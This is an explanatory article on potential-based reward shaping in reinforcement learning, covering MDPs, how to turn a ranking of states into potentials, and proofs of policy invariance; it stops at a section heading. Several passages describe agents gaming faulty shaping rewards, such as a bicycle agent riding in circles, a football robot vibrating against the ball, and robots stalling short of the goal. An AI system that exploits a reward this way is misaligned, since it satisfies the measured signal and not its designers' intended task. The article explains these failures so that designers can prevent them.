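# Turning a ranking of states into potential-based reward shaping

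## States, rewards and rankings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the task's designer decides how to compute it. Reward shaping adds extra reward so that the agent learns faster. Designers use it when the task itself rarely gives reward. Because the agent maximises the total, including the additions, it may learn behaviour the designer did not intend.

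Potential-based reward shaping restricts additions to the reward to one form, which depends on a single number for each state of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that additions of this form leave the optimal policies unchanged. Someone still has to supply the numbers, and a designer usually has only a ranking of the states. For example, the designer may know that one square of a maze is nearer the exit than another, or that a half-built tower is closer to finished than a heap of blocks.

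### The parts of a task

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. Sutton and Barto (2018) give the standard textbook account in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that still affects the future. For example, a bicycle's state must include its lean as well as its position, because a bicycle leaning hard to the left has different prospects from an upright one in the same spot. A ranking of states can take account of the lean only if the state includes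 it.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. To compare policies one needs a measure of how well a run went. That measure is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards along the run:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number, at most 1, that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it follows the next action, as 0.9 if it comes one step later, and as about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. A discount factor below 1 keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite in tasks that never end. Many tasks end in a terminal state, such as a goal or a crash, after which no reward follows. In these tasks γ may equal 1.

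The optimal value V\*(s) is the best expected return that any policy can obtain from state s. Q\*(s, a) is the best expected return from s after a particular first action a. Each follows from the other:

Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [reward + γV\*(next state)]

V\*(s) = the largest Q\*(s, a) over all actions a

A policy is optimal if it obtains V\* from every state. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy and may have many, but they all share the same V\* and Q\*. An agent that knows Q\* can act optimally by picking an action with the highest Q\* in each state. It doesn't need to look ahead, because Q\* already accounts for later rewards.

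### A corridor with a goal at its end

In this example, an agent moves along a corridor of four cells, s1 to s4, with a goal beyond s4. It can step left or right, and a step left from s1 leaves it where it is. Moves are deterministic. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

Stepping right from s4 earns a reward of 1 immediately, so V\*(s4) = 1. Each extra step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, so V\*(s3) = 0.9, V\*(s2) = 0.81 and V\*(s1) = 0.729. Stepping left delays the reward. From s4 it leads to s3, where the best return is 0.9, so the best return after stepping left is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

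| Cell | Q\* of a step right | Q\* of a step left | V\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| s2 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| s3 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| s4 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |

The only optimal policy is to step right everywhere. The goal has an optimal value of 0 because the agent receives the reward on entering it and none afterwards. So V\* increases along the corridor and then drops to 0 at the goal, which any sensible ranking would put at the top.

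Discounting here favors quicker escapes as well as keeping sums finite. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a maze robot that earns 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and shows no improvement at escaping. A run of ten steps and a run of ten thousand both have a return of 1, so the return doesn't favor the quicker one. In the corridor, the discount factor of 0.9 reduces the return with each extra step taken to reach the exit. A designer could get a similar effect by giving a reward of −1 for every step before the exit, which Sutton and Barto mention as common practice for mazes.

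### When reward is sparse

The corridor has a sparse reward, meaning the reward is zero except on success or failure. A new agent has no estimate that favours right over left, so it moves at random. From s1, a random walk takes 20 steps on average to reach the goal, though the shortest path takes four. That is tolerable, but in a corridor of 100 cells the average is 10,100 steps. Random movement takes far longer in tasks where a mistake undoes earlier progress. If every step left sent the agent back to s1, a random walk would take about two million steps to reach the goal in a corridor of only 20 cells.

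After the agent first reaches the goal, it needs more runs to learn the value of earlier states. Q-learning, a common method, keeps a table with an estimate of Q\* for each state and action. After every step it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. If all entries start at zero, the first success changes only the entry for stepping right in s4. If the agent then goes straight down the corridor on each later run, the entry for stepping right in s3 first changes on the second run, and the entry for s1 does not change until the fourth.

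Sutton and Barto describe agents that wander aimlessly for long periods, which Marvin Minsky called the "plateau problem" in 1961. They also recount how Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola tried in 2016 to teach a simulated glider to soar on rising air, in runs of two and a half minutes with a decision every second. Reddy and colleagues first rewarded the glider at the end of each run for the height it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground, but learning failed. Learning worked best when the reward at every step combined the vertical speed and acceleration of the surrounding air. This rewarded something that usually accompanies success instead of rewarding the task itself. The two are closely related for a glider in a column of rising air, but a designer cannot count on that in general.

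### Order and size

A progress measure is any rule for judging which of two states is further along in a task, or further from failure. Examples include distance to the goal and a person's judgement of which of two photographs of a half-laid table shows more progress. In the corridor, anyone can see that s3 is further along than s2 without calculating optimal values.

Some progress measures give a designer more information than others. Suppose three runners finish a race in 31:02, 31:03 and 34:40. Their finishing places are ordinal information, which is information about order only. Labelling the runners 1, 2 and 50 instead of 1, 2 and 3 would record the same order. This change is a strictly increasing recoding, which replaces the numbers in a ranking with others that keep the same order.

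The finishing times are cardinal information, meaning they show the size of differences. If the timekeeper converts minutes to seconds, or starts the clock an hour before the gun, the gap between second and third is still 217 times the gap between first and second. Multiplying the times by a positive number or adding a constant preserves such comparisons, but other recodings do not. The places alone don't show that the first two runners finished almost together.

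The optimal values in the corridor are cardinal. The gaps in value between neighbouring cells grow towards the goal, from 0.081 to 0.09 to 0.1. The ranking "s1, s2, s3, s4, goal" gives the order of the states but not the size of these gaps.

### Paying for progress

In *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (1994), a doctoral thesis at MIT, Matarić made an early attempt to turn progress into reward. The thesis proposed "progress estimators", which give a robot positive or negative reinforcement according to its measurable progress towards a particular goal. *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996) summarises the test, in which four wheeled robots with grippers had to learn to forage by collecting pucks and bringing them home. Each robot chose among ready-made behaviours, such as searching, homing and avoiding others, based on whether it held a puck, whether it was at home, whether another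 robot was near, and whether it was night. These four yes-or-no conditions give only sixteen situations, so the task should in theory be easy to learn, but noise and the other robots prevented quick and even exploration.

Matarić compared three ways of rewarding the robots in twenty trials. The first gave separate rewards for several goals and added progress estimators, the second gave only the separate rewards, and the third was Q-learning with reward only when a robot dropped a puck in the home region. Matarić concluded that building knowledge of the task into the reward in this way speeds learning and makes it possible in noisy surroundings. The estimators were meant to stop robots from switching back and forth between behaviours and to make them less likely to earn reward for a wrong behaviour that reached the goal by luck. Matarić also remarked that immediate reinforcement normally keeps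 the sign of an error and discards its magnitude, and suggested weighting reward by the progress made, so that it reflects how much better one state is than another as well as which is better.

Four years after the thesis, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. They drew on behavioural psychology, where "shaping" had an older sense: B. F. Skinner trained animals by rewarding rough approximations to a behaviour and then gradually asking for more. In their first experiments Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. On part of each circle it approached the goal and collected reward, and the rest of the circle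 cost it nothing. Such behaviour, they wrote in a passage that Toryn Klassen quotes in slides of 2016 on the paper by Ng and colleagues, was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". (Tracks of Randløv's bicycle now decorate the cover of Sutton and Barto's textbook.)

The bicycle reward was faulty because it gave a bonus for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away. The ranking itself, which placed states nearer the goal higher, was correct. The same fault appears in the corridor if every step right earns a bonus of 0.5 and a step left earns nothing. An agent in s4 that enters the goal then collects 1.5, and the run ends. An agent that instead steps back to s3, returns to s4 and repeats this forever collects 0.5 at every second step. Its discounted return is 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, which is more than it would get by entering the goal.

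A bonus below about 0.27 would do no harm, because entering the goal would still give the higher return. That threshold depends on the discount factor and on the reward at the goal. Without discounting, no bonus is small enough to be safe, since any bonus that an agent can collect forever will eventually outweigh a single reward. In an undiscounted example of Klassen's, each move gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives 100, but adding 3 for every move in the right direction makes endless circling the better choice.

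### Rewarding a difference in potential

Sutton and Barto would keep a ranking of states out of the reward, so that it can guide learning without becoming a new goal. In their view, the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. They warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. They recommend putting the designer's knowledge into the agent's initial estimate of the optimal values, which experience then corrects, though they note that this does not always speed learning.

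Ng and colleagues kept the extra reward and restricted its form. The designer gives each state s one number, Φ(s), by means of a potential function Φ. At every step the agent then receives, on top of the ordinary reward, the shaping term

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With γ = 1, the shaping reward is the change in potential. A step from s3 to s4 adds Φ(s4) − Φ(s3) and the step back subtracts the same amount, so an agent that moves back and forth between the two cells receives zero net shaping reward. Matarić's definition of a progress estimator also allowed negative reinforcement, but it did not require the penalty for losing progress to equal the reward for the matching gain.

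Ng and colleagues proved that adding the shaping term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance. This holds for any potential function, even a poorly chosen one, provided terminal states are handled carefully. They also proved that no other kind of added reward guarantees this in every MDP, and they traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that did not come from a potential. However, the teaching notes *Reward shaping* warn that a potential can slow learning as well as speed it up.

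The formula needs a numerical potential for each state, and different potentials that fit the same ranking can give very different rewards. If the four cells have potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and γ = 0.9, the step from s3 to s4 earns 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, and the step back earns 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3. With potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 100, the same two steps earn 87 and −97.3. Both sets of potentials fit the designer's ranking, which gives no reason to prefer either.

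## Giving numbers to a ranking of states

The corridor's four cells were easy to number because they are in a line. Other rankings are harder to number, and for some it is impossible. Economists met this problem when they tried to represent a person's preferences among goods with a utility function, which gives each good a number. The same mathematics applies to a ranking of states. A higher-ranked state must get a larger number, and tied states must get equal numbers.

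### Rankings that have a numbering

Numbers can represent a ranking only if it is complete and transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, explain the two conditions through a questionnaire in which a person compares every pair of alternatives. Completeness means that every question has an answer, which may be a tie. Transitivity means that if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.

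Sensible-looking rules can break transitivity. Suppose a designer compares half-laid tables on plates, glasses and cutlery, and ranks one table above another if it is better on at least two of the three. From best to worst, the tables are a, b, c on plates, b, c, a on glasses, and c, a, b on cutlery. Then a ranks above b, b above c, and c above a. No potential function Φ can match this ranking, because it would need Φ(a) > Φ(b) > Φ(c) > Φ(a).

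People's direct judgements also contain such cycles. An online questionnaire by Osborne and Rubinstein asked for 36 comparisons among nine weekend holidays. By April 2018 it had about 1,300 responses, and only 15% had no violations of transitivity. Two of the nine descriptions listed the same hotel, food and price in a different order, and a quarter of the participants contradicted themselves when comparing these two and another similar holiday. A designer who compares many pairs of states by eye should expect some cycles too, although judging which of two states is further along may be easier than choosing a holiday.

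If a ranking of finitely many states is complete and transitive, the states can always be numbered to match it. The designer gives the number 1 to the lowest state, or to several if they tie for lowest, and sets them aside. The lowest of the remaining states get 2, and so on until none are left. Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this with a cinema of 40 rows and 50 columns. A visitor wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The procedure gives the seat in row r and column c the number 50r − c + 1, which runs from 1 for the worst seat to 2,000 for the best.

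When a task has infinitely many states, whole numbers may not be enough to represent the ranking. Suppose a robot is looking for a key in a building with infinitely many rooms. Every state with the key ranks above every state without it, and otherwise a state ranks higher the more rooms the robot has searched. Infinitely many states without the key then lie between "no key, no rooms searched" and the lowest state with the key, so no whole number is large enough for the lowest state with the key. (An exercise in Osborne and Rubinstein's book has the same structure, with every even number ranked above every odd one.) The designer can use fractions instead, assigning n/(n + 1) to a state without the key and 1 + n/(n + 1) to a state with it, where n is the number of rooms searched.

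The same method works for any countable set of states, meaning one whose members can be put in a list, even an endless one. The designer goes down the list and gives the first state 0. Each later state gets the same number as any earlier state it ties with. If it ties with none, it gets a number between those of the states ranked just above and just below it so far. If it ranks above every earlier state, its number goes between the highest so far and 1, and if it ranks below them all, between −1 and the lowest so far. Such a number always exists, because there is another number between any two different numbers.

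### Where numbers run out

The positions on a continuous line or plane cannot all be listed, but many rankings of them are easy to express as numbers. If the designer ranks positions by how close they are to a goal, each position's number can be minus its distance to the goal. A lexicographic order is harder to express this way. It compares states by one criterion and uses a second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

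Suppose a designer ranks the states of a drone by its clearance from the nearest obstacle and, only where clearances are equal, by its closeness to the destination. Both are real numbers from 0 to 1. For every clearance x, the state (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so Φ(x, 1) must be greater than Φ(x, 0), with a gap between them. The gaps for different clearances cannot overlap, since every state with a larger clearance ranks above every state with a smaller one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every clearance has a fraction of its own. Because all fractions can be put in a list, the clearances could be listed too, but Cantor proved that the real numbers from 0 to 1 cannot be listed, so no numbering of this ranking exists. Osborne and Rubinstein, who give this proof, credit the result to a footnote in a 1954 paper by the economist Gerard Debreu.

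Debreu also found the general condition for an uncountable set, which *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) restates. A numbering exists exactly when some countable selection of states is dense in the ranking, meaning that whenever a ranks below b and neither belongs to the selection, some selected state lies strictly between them. For a ranking by distance, one state at each rational distance is enough. The drone's ranking would need a separate selected state for nearly every clearance, and there are uncountably many clearances.

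Shi, Wang and Zhang show in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* that a lexicographic order has a numbering if and only if at most one criterion has uncountably many levels and that criterion, if there is one, comes last. Ranking states by subgoals completed, then by distance to the next subgoal, therefore has a numbering. With k subgoals completed and a distance d remaining, Φ = k − d/(1 + d) works because the fraction always stays below 1. The reverse order, with distance first and subgoals as the tie-breaker, has no numbering if distance varies continuously.

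The shaping term is added to the task's ordinary reward, so if that reward is a single number, the shaping term must be one too. Lists of utilities therefore do not fit such a task. In Hausner's theory, each outcome has such a list, and the first entry in which two lists differ decides between them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) builds on a theorem Hausner proved in 1954 and deals with Markov decision processes whose objectives have a strict order of priority.

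Rounding is usually the simpler solution for a designer. If the drone's clearance and closeness each have 1,000 levels, the cinema formula applies again, with one level of clearance counting as much as 1,000 levels of closeness. Rounding ignores small differences in clearance but preserves policy invariance. But one level of closeness changes the potential by only about a millionth of its range, so the shaping term provides hardly any guidance towards the destination.

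### Ties and missing comparisons

A missing comparison means that the designer has not judged how two states compare, which is different from judging them equally far along, as in a tie. Missing comparisons arise when a designer has several criteria and ranks one state above another only if all the criteria agree, which Osborne and Rubinstein call the unanimity rule. The resulting order is transitive, but it leaves two states unranked when the criteria conflict.

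A robot must fetch a cup and a plate. Having both is further along than having one, and having one is further along than having neither, but the designer has no view on whether having only the cup is further along than having only the plate. The ranking can be completed in three ways, with the cup alone above, below or level with the plate alone. Each gives a potential that respects every judgment the designer made.

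| Completion | Neither | Cup only | Plate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate ahead of cup | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cup ahead of plate | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Tie | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A partial ranking can always be completed. *Extending Utility Representations of Partial Orders* cites the general result, Szpilrajn's theorem, that every strict partial order extends to a linear one, meaning a complete order without ties. With finitely many states, the designer can repeatedly remove a state that has no remaining state below it and number the states in the order of removal. The number of completions grows quickly, and with three objects to fetch there are already 48 without ties. All of them can serve as potentials, but they favour different routes, and the designer's original judgements give no reason to prefer one route to another. Using the number of objects fetched as the potential treats the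 routes alike.

Designers often complete a ranking by adding up scores, one for each feature. If every weight is positive, the sum agrees with the unanimity rule wherever that rule applies, and elsewhere the sizes of the scores determine the order. Not every complete ranking comes from such a sum. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's exercises, a person looking for a flat prefers 5 rooms on floor 12 to 4 rooms on floor 20, 4 rooms on floor 5 to 2 rooms on floor 12, and 2 rooms on floor 20 to 5 rooms on floor 5. These preferences contain no cycle, but adding a score for rooms to a score for the floor cannot reproduce them. The three preferred flats and the three rejected flats have the same room counts (5, 4 and 2) and the same floors (12, 5 and 20), so their total scores would be equal, although the preferred flats should have the higher total. A ranking of this kind needs a potential that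 depends on the combination of features, not on a separate score for each.

### Keeping the numbers within bounds

A strictly increasing recoding can fit any numbering into a bounded interval. For example, replacing each number x with x/(1 + |x|) gives values between −1 and 1. It turns 1 into 0.5, 10 into about 0.91 and 1,000 into about 0.999. Every ranking that has a numbering therefore has a bounded one, and the designer can multiply it by a positive constant to widen or narrow its range.

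With finitely many states the potential is bounded anyway. With infinitely many, bounds matter because of what the shaping terms add up to. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, write the discounted total over a run of T steps as

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The potentials of all the states between the first and last cancel. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the term γᵀΦ(last state) approaches zero as the run gets longer, but it may not if Φ is unbounded.

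An agent starts in the first cell of an endless one-way corridor, with γ = 0.9. It can wait there for a reward of 0.05 per step, or walk right and earn nothing from then on. Waiting forever has a return of 0.5, so it is optimal. Suppose the first cell has a potential of 1 and every later cell has 1/0.9 times the potential of the cell before it. Each step right then has a shaping term of 0.9 × Φ(next cell) − Φ(current cell) = 0. Each step of waiting has a shaping term of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which comes to −1 when discounted over an endless run. Shaping therefore lowers the return for waiting to −0.5 and leaves the return for walking at 0, so walking becomes optimal.

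Recoding each potential x as x/(1 + |x|) fixes this and keeps the cells in the same order. The first cell's potential becomes 0.5 and the others stay below 1. Every endless run then receives −0.5 in shaping reward whether the agent waits or walks, so waiting is again better by 0.5.

### Why paying for direction fails

Instead of numbering the states, a designer who knows only their order could give the agent +1 for every move up the ranking and −1 for every move down. Unlike the reward that led Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent to ride in circles, this penalizes lost progress.

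A reward of +1 for moving to a higher-ranked state and −1 for moving to a lower-ranked one still fails when the agent can undo several steps of progress in one. For example, a robot may need two moves to stack blocks but only one push to scatter them. Suppose states s1, s2 and s3 have ranks 1, 2 and 3, and the agent moves from s1 to s2 to s3 and back to s1. Each loop earns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeatedly building and scattering the same stack.

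Changing the size of the penalty does not help. Suppose every move up adds a reward of p and every move down subtracts q. If the agent can also step from s2 back to s1, then going up one rank and down again must give zero net reward, so q = p. The lap through s3 must also give zero net reward, so q = 2p. Both hold only if p and q are zero. The penalty for falling from s3 to s1 has to equal the combined reward for the two rises, and be larger than the penalty for falling from s2 to s1. The order of the states does not determine these sizes.

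A potential function sets the size of each extra reward by giving every state a number. If three states have potentials of 1, 2 and 3 and there is no discounting, the moves in a lap through them and back to the first earn 1, 1 and −2. These rewards cancel, as they would with any other spacing. In *Shaping*, lecture slides from Brown University, Parr (2024) presents this as the intuition behind the method, which requires the extra rewards around every cycle of states to sum to zero when there is no discounting. Parr gives the example of a football robot whose bonus for getting the ball breaks this rule, so it learns to vibrate against the ball and never tries to score.

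With discounting, plain differences in potential are not enough. The table compares three ways of rewarding the agent on the loop, with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 1, 2 and 3. The agent starts in s1 and can either circle the loop or wait in s1 forever.

| Extra reward | Moves s1→s2, s2→s3, s3→s1 | Total for circling | Total for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 up, −1 down | 1, 1, −1 | 4.02 | 0 |
| Φ(next) − Φ(current) | 1, 1, −2 | 1.03 | 0 |
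| γΦ(next) − Φ(current) | 0.8, 0.7, −2.1 | −1 | −1 |

The undiscounted difference favours circling because the gains in each lap come before the loss, which is therefore discounted more. Parr notes that people sometimes leave out the discount factor in practice. With the discount factor included, the shaping term gives the agent a negative reward for waiting in a state with positive potential, and the two totals both equal −Φ(s1), which depends only on the starting state.

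### Testing a given reward

Jenner and colleagues describe the shaping term as a gradient, by analogy with height on a hill. The net height gained on a walk depends only on where the walk starts and ends. Similarly, when step rewards come from a potential, any two routes with the same first state, last state and number of steps T have the same discounted total. The number of steps matters because discounting multiplies the last state's potential by γᵀ.

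They also prove a converse result, that for γ below 1 and bounded rewards, a step reward comes from a bounded potential exactly when all endless runs from the same state have the same discounted total. If the agent could only go around a single loop, any reward would meet this condition, because there would be only one run from each state.

The construction in their proof is also a practical test for a reward R in a task with finitely many states. The test requires a starting state where the agent can wait and from which it can reach every other state.

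1. Set Φ(start) = R(waiting in start)/(γ − 1). No other value is possible, because the shaping term for waiting is γΦ(start) − Φ(start).
2. Work outwards from the starting state. When a move leads from a state with a known potential to a new one, set Φ(new state) = (R + Φ(known state))/γ.
3. Check every remaining move. If R differs from γΦ(next) − Φ(current) anywhere, no potential produces this reward.

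For the last row of the table, we can recover the potentials from the rewards alone. Waiting in s1 earns −0.1, so Φ(s1) = −0.1/−0.1 = 1. The move to s2 earns 0.8, so Φ(s2) = 1.8/0.9 = 2, and the move to s3 earns 0.7, so Φ(s3) = 2.7/0.9 = 3. The remaining move, back to s1, should then earn 0.9 × 1 − 3 = −2.1, which matches its reward in the table.

For the reward of +1 up and −1 down, waiting earns 0, so Φ(s1) = 0 and Φ(s2) = 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The move to s3 gives Φ(s3) = 2.11/0.9, or about 2.35. The fall to s1 should therefore earn −2.35, but it earns −1. More generally, if the agent can wait in every state and waiting always earns 0, step 1 makes every potential 0. In a discounted task where the agent can always wait, a potential therefore cannot reward progress unless waiting is penalized.

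A quicker check compares pairs of two-step routes that start at the same state and end at the same state, which Jenner and colleagues call diamonds. Both routes must have the same discounted total reward. Jenner and colleagues prove that checking every diamond is sufficient if any two moves out of a state can be followed by moves that lead to a common state. This condition holds wherever the agent can undo each move with the next one, as in an open grid, and comparing trips to a neighbouring state and back is then enough. In a corridor where the ranking rises to the right, a reward of +1 for each step up and −1 for each step down fails this check when γ = 0.9. From the middle, a step right and back gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, but a step left and back gives −1 + 0.9 = −0.1.

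Comparing finite routes can miss a fault when routes split and never rejoin. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a state that leads to two endless one-way paths that never meet. No two different routes have the same start and end, so every reward passes the comparison, even one that gives 1 per step on one path and 0 on the other. That reward comes from an unbounded potential, and it can change which path is optimal.

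## Why the shaping term leaves optimal policies unchanged, and the conditions it needs

A shaping term computed from a potential changes the return of every run by an amount that depends only on the starting state. The agent's actions cannot affect that amount, so shaping does not change how policies rank. This holds only if the shaping term includes the discount factor, terminal states have a potential of zero, and the potentials do not grow too fast. If a designer breaks one of these conditions, the agent may learn to hover near a goal or jump off a cliff instead of finishing its task.

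### Adding up the shaping terms

Let Φ₀ be the potential of the state where a run starts, Φ₁ the potential of the state after one step, and so on. Over three steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials in between cancel. The agent receives γΦ₁ for arriving in the second state and gives back Φ₁ when it leaves, one step later. Discounting multiplies that later amount by γ, so the two are equal. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After T steps this gives the total stated earlier, γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(start). The first part vanishes in endless runs with a bounded potential and γ below 1, and also in runs that end in a terminal state with a potential of zero. In both cases

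shaped return = original return − Φ(start)

Suppose the four cells of the corridor have potentials 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the goal has potential 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from s1 to the goal receives the following rewards.

| Step | Shaping term | Task reward | Total | Total after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 → s2 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| s2 → s3 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
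| s3 → s4 | 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.486 |
| s4 → goal | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 | 1 | −3 | −2.187 |

The last column adds up to −0.271, which is the original return of 0.729 minus the starting potential of 1. The final step has a shaped reward of −3, even though it enters the goal, because the shaping term subtracts the potential of s4. Reaching the goal is still better than not reaching it, since an agent that never does has a shaped return of −1.

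A detour lowers the return by the same amount with or without shaping. If the agent goes from s1 to s2, back to s1 and then straight to the goal, its original return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.590, and its shaped return is about −0.410. Both are 0.139 lower than for the direct route.

The equation holds for each run, so it also holds for the average over runs, whatever the transition probabilities are. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's average return from a given start by the same amount, so the order of all policies, including bad ones, and the gaps between them stay the same. Ng and colleagues pointed out that a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is therefore nearly optimal for the original. If the start is random, shaping lowers every policy's average return by the average starting potential.

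The argument also covers agents that cannot see the whole state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross small grid worlds while seeing only a patch of 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 cells, but the potential used the full map. The sum telescopes on every run, including runs of policies that rely only on the visible patch.

### The same result from the Bellman equation

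Q-learning works with estimates of Q\*, so it helps to see what shaping does to Q\* directly. Putting the earlier formula for V\* into the one for Q\* gives the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ max Q\*(next state, a′)]

Here R is the task reward and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and on the right also add and subtract γΦ(next state):

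Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(next state, a′) − Φ(next state))]

The subtracted Φ(next state) can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every a′. The first three terms in the square brackets are the task reward plus the shaping term. So Q\* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. For γ below 1 and bounded rewards, that equation has only one bounded solution, and therefore

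shaped Q\* = Q\* − Φ

The same subtraction gives the shaped V\*. In the corridor, the new values are as follows.

| Cell | Shaped Q\* of a step right | Shaped Q\* of a step left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | −0.271 | −0.344 | 0.073 |
| s2 | −1.19 | −1.344 | 0.154 |
| s3 | −2.1 | −2.271 | 0.171 |
| s4 | −3 | −3.19 | 0.19 |

Shaping leaves the differences between action values within each state unchanged, so stepping right is still best everywhere. It does change comparisons between states. The shaped values fall towards the goal, from −0.271 in s1 to −3 in s4, although s4 is the better state. This does not mislead the agent, because it only chooses between actions in its current state.

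### Bad rankings pass the same proof

Neither proof assumes that states with higher potentials are closer to success. If the designer reverses the corridor's ranking and uses potentials of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the four steps to the goal earn shaped rewards of −1.3, −1.2, −1.1 and 0. The shaped return is −3.271, which is 0.729 − 4. Walking straight to the goal is still optimal, and it would also be optimal if the potentials were chosen at random.

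Policy invariance is therefore no evidence that a ranking is good. With the reversed ranking, a new agent in s1 receives −1.3 for stepping right and only −0.4 for bumping into the wall on the left. It will avoid stepping right until it has reached the goal often enough to learn otherwise. Even if the agent eventually learns the optimal policy, the designer still does not know whether the ranking helped or hindered it.

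The guarantee does limit the harm from mistakes in a ranking. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) had a model that takes images and text as input judge which of two pictures showed a state closer to the goal. They chose a small, cheap model and accepted less accurate judgements. They reasoned that errors in a potential reduce how much shaping speeds up learning but do not change which policies are best, whereas errors in a learned reward can.

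### Leaving out the discount factor

In the earlier loop example, leaving the discount factor out of the shaping term made circling look better than waiting. Adding up the plain differences, Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), shows what the agent maximises instead. It receives the potential Φ₁ on the first step and gives it back on the second, when it counts for only γΦ₁. The agent keeps the difference, (1 − γ)Φ₁. The same happens with every later potential, so over an endless run the extra rewards add up to

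−Φ(start) + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …)

With positive potentials, the agent now earns a reward for every step it spends in a state, and the reward is larger in states with a higher potential. In the corridor, states s1 to s4 have potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the goal has a potential of 0. Walking from s1 to the goal has a return of 0.523 under this reward, while walking to s4 and then moving between s3 and s4 forever has a return of 2.326. The agent therefore does best by staying just short of the goal.

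*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen et al., 2025) calls this the "semantic trap". Its system uses camera images to estimate a robot's progress on a task as a number between 0 and 1. The paper shows that a robot rewarded with the plain increase in progress will maximise the discounted sum of its progress over time, so it may stay in a safe, fairly advanced state rather than attempt a risky final step.

For example, suppose a robot holds a peg above a hole, where its progress is 0.9. If it pushes, it has a 30% chance of inserting the peg, which gives a reward of 1, ends the run and brings progress to 1. Otherwise it drops the peg, cannot recover it, and stays at a progress of 0.2. Judged by the task reward alone, pushing is worth 0.3 and holding still is worth 0. Plain differences add 0.1 for success and −0.7 for failure:

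0.3 × 1.1 + 0.7 × (−0.7) = −0.16

Holding still remains worth 0, so the robot never pushes. With γ = 0.9 back in the shaping term, holding still earns −0.09 at every step, or −0.9 in total. Pushing is worth −0.33, so the robot pushes.

In tests on three tasks with real robots, Tan and colleagues found an average success rate of 85.0% with the full method and 41.3% without the policy-invariant shaping. Without the shaping, the robots reached states that were good enough and stayed there. This fits the derivation, but the missing discount factor may not explain the whole drop. The plain progress reward in the derivation has no separate reward for finishing. If the robots in the test had none either, that would also have weakened their incentive to finish.

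If all the potentials are negative, as with the common choice of minus the distance to the goal, leaving out the discount factor has the opposite effect. Each extra step then adds a penalty, so the agent gains by ending the run early, even by crashing.

The correct shaping term can look faulty to a designer who inspects single steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split it into two parts:

F = [Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)] + (γ − 1)Φ(next state)

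The first part is progress. The second is a small reward or penalty that the agent receives even if it makes no progress. In their grid worlds, the potential was −1 at the start and rose towards 0 at the goal, with γ = 0.99, so an agent that turned on the spot or bumped into a wall near the start received about 0.01 each time. A designer who deletes this bonus for doing nothing makes the error described above.

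Automated reward design can lead to the same error. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model writes the extra rewards, and nothing requires it to include the discount factor. The paper therefore does not claim policy invariance for these rewards, and warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer runs.

### Terminal states need a potential of zero

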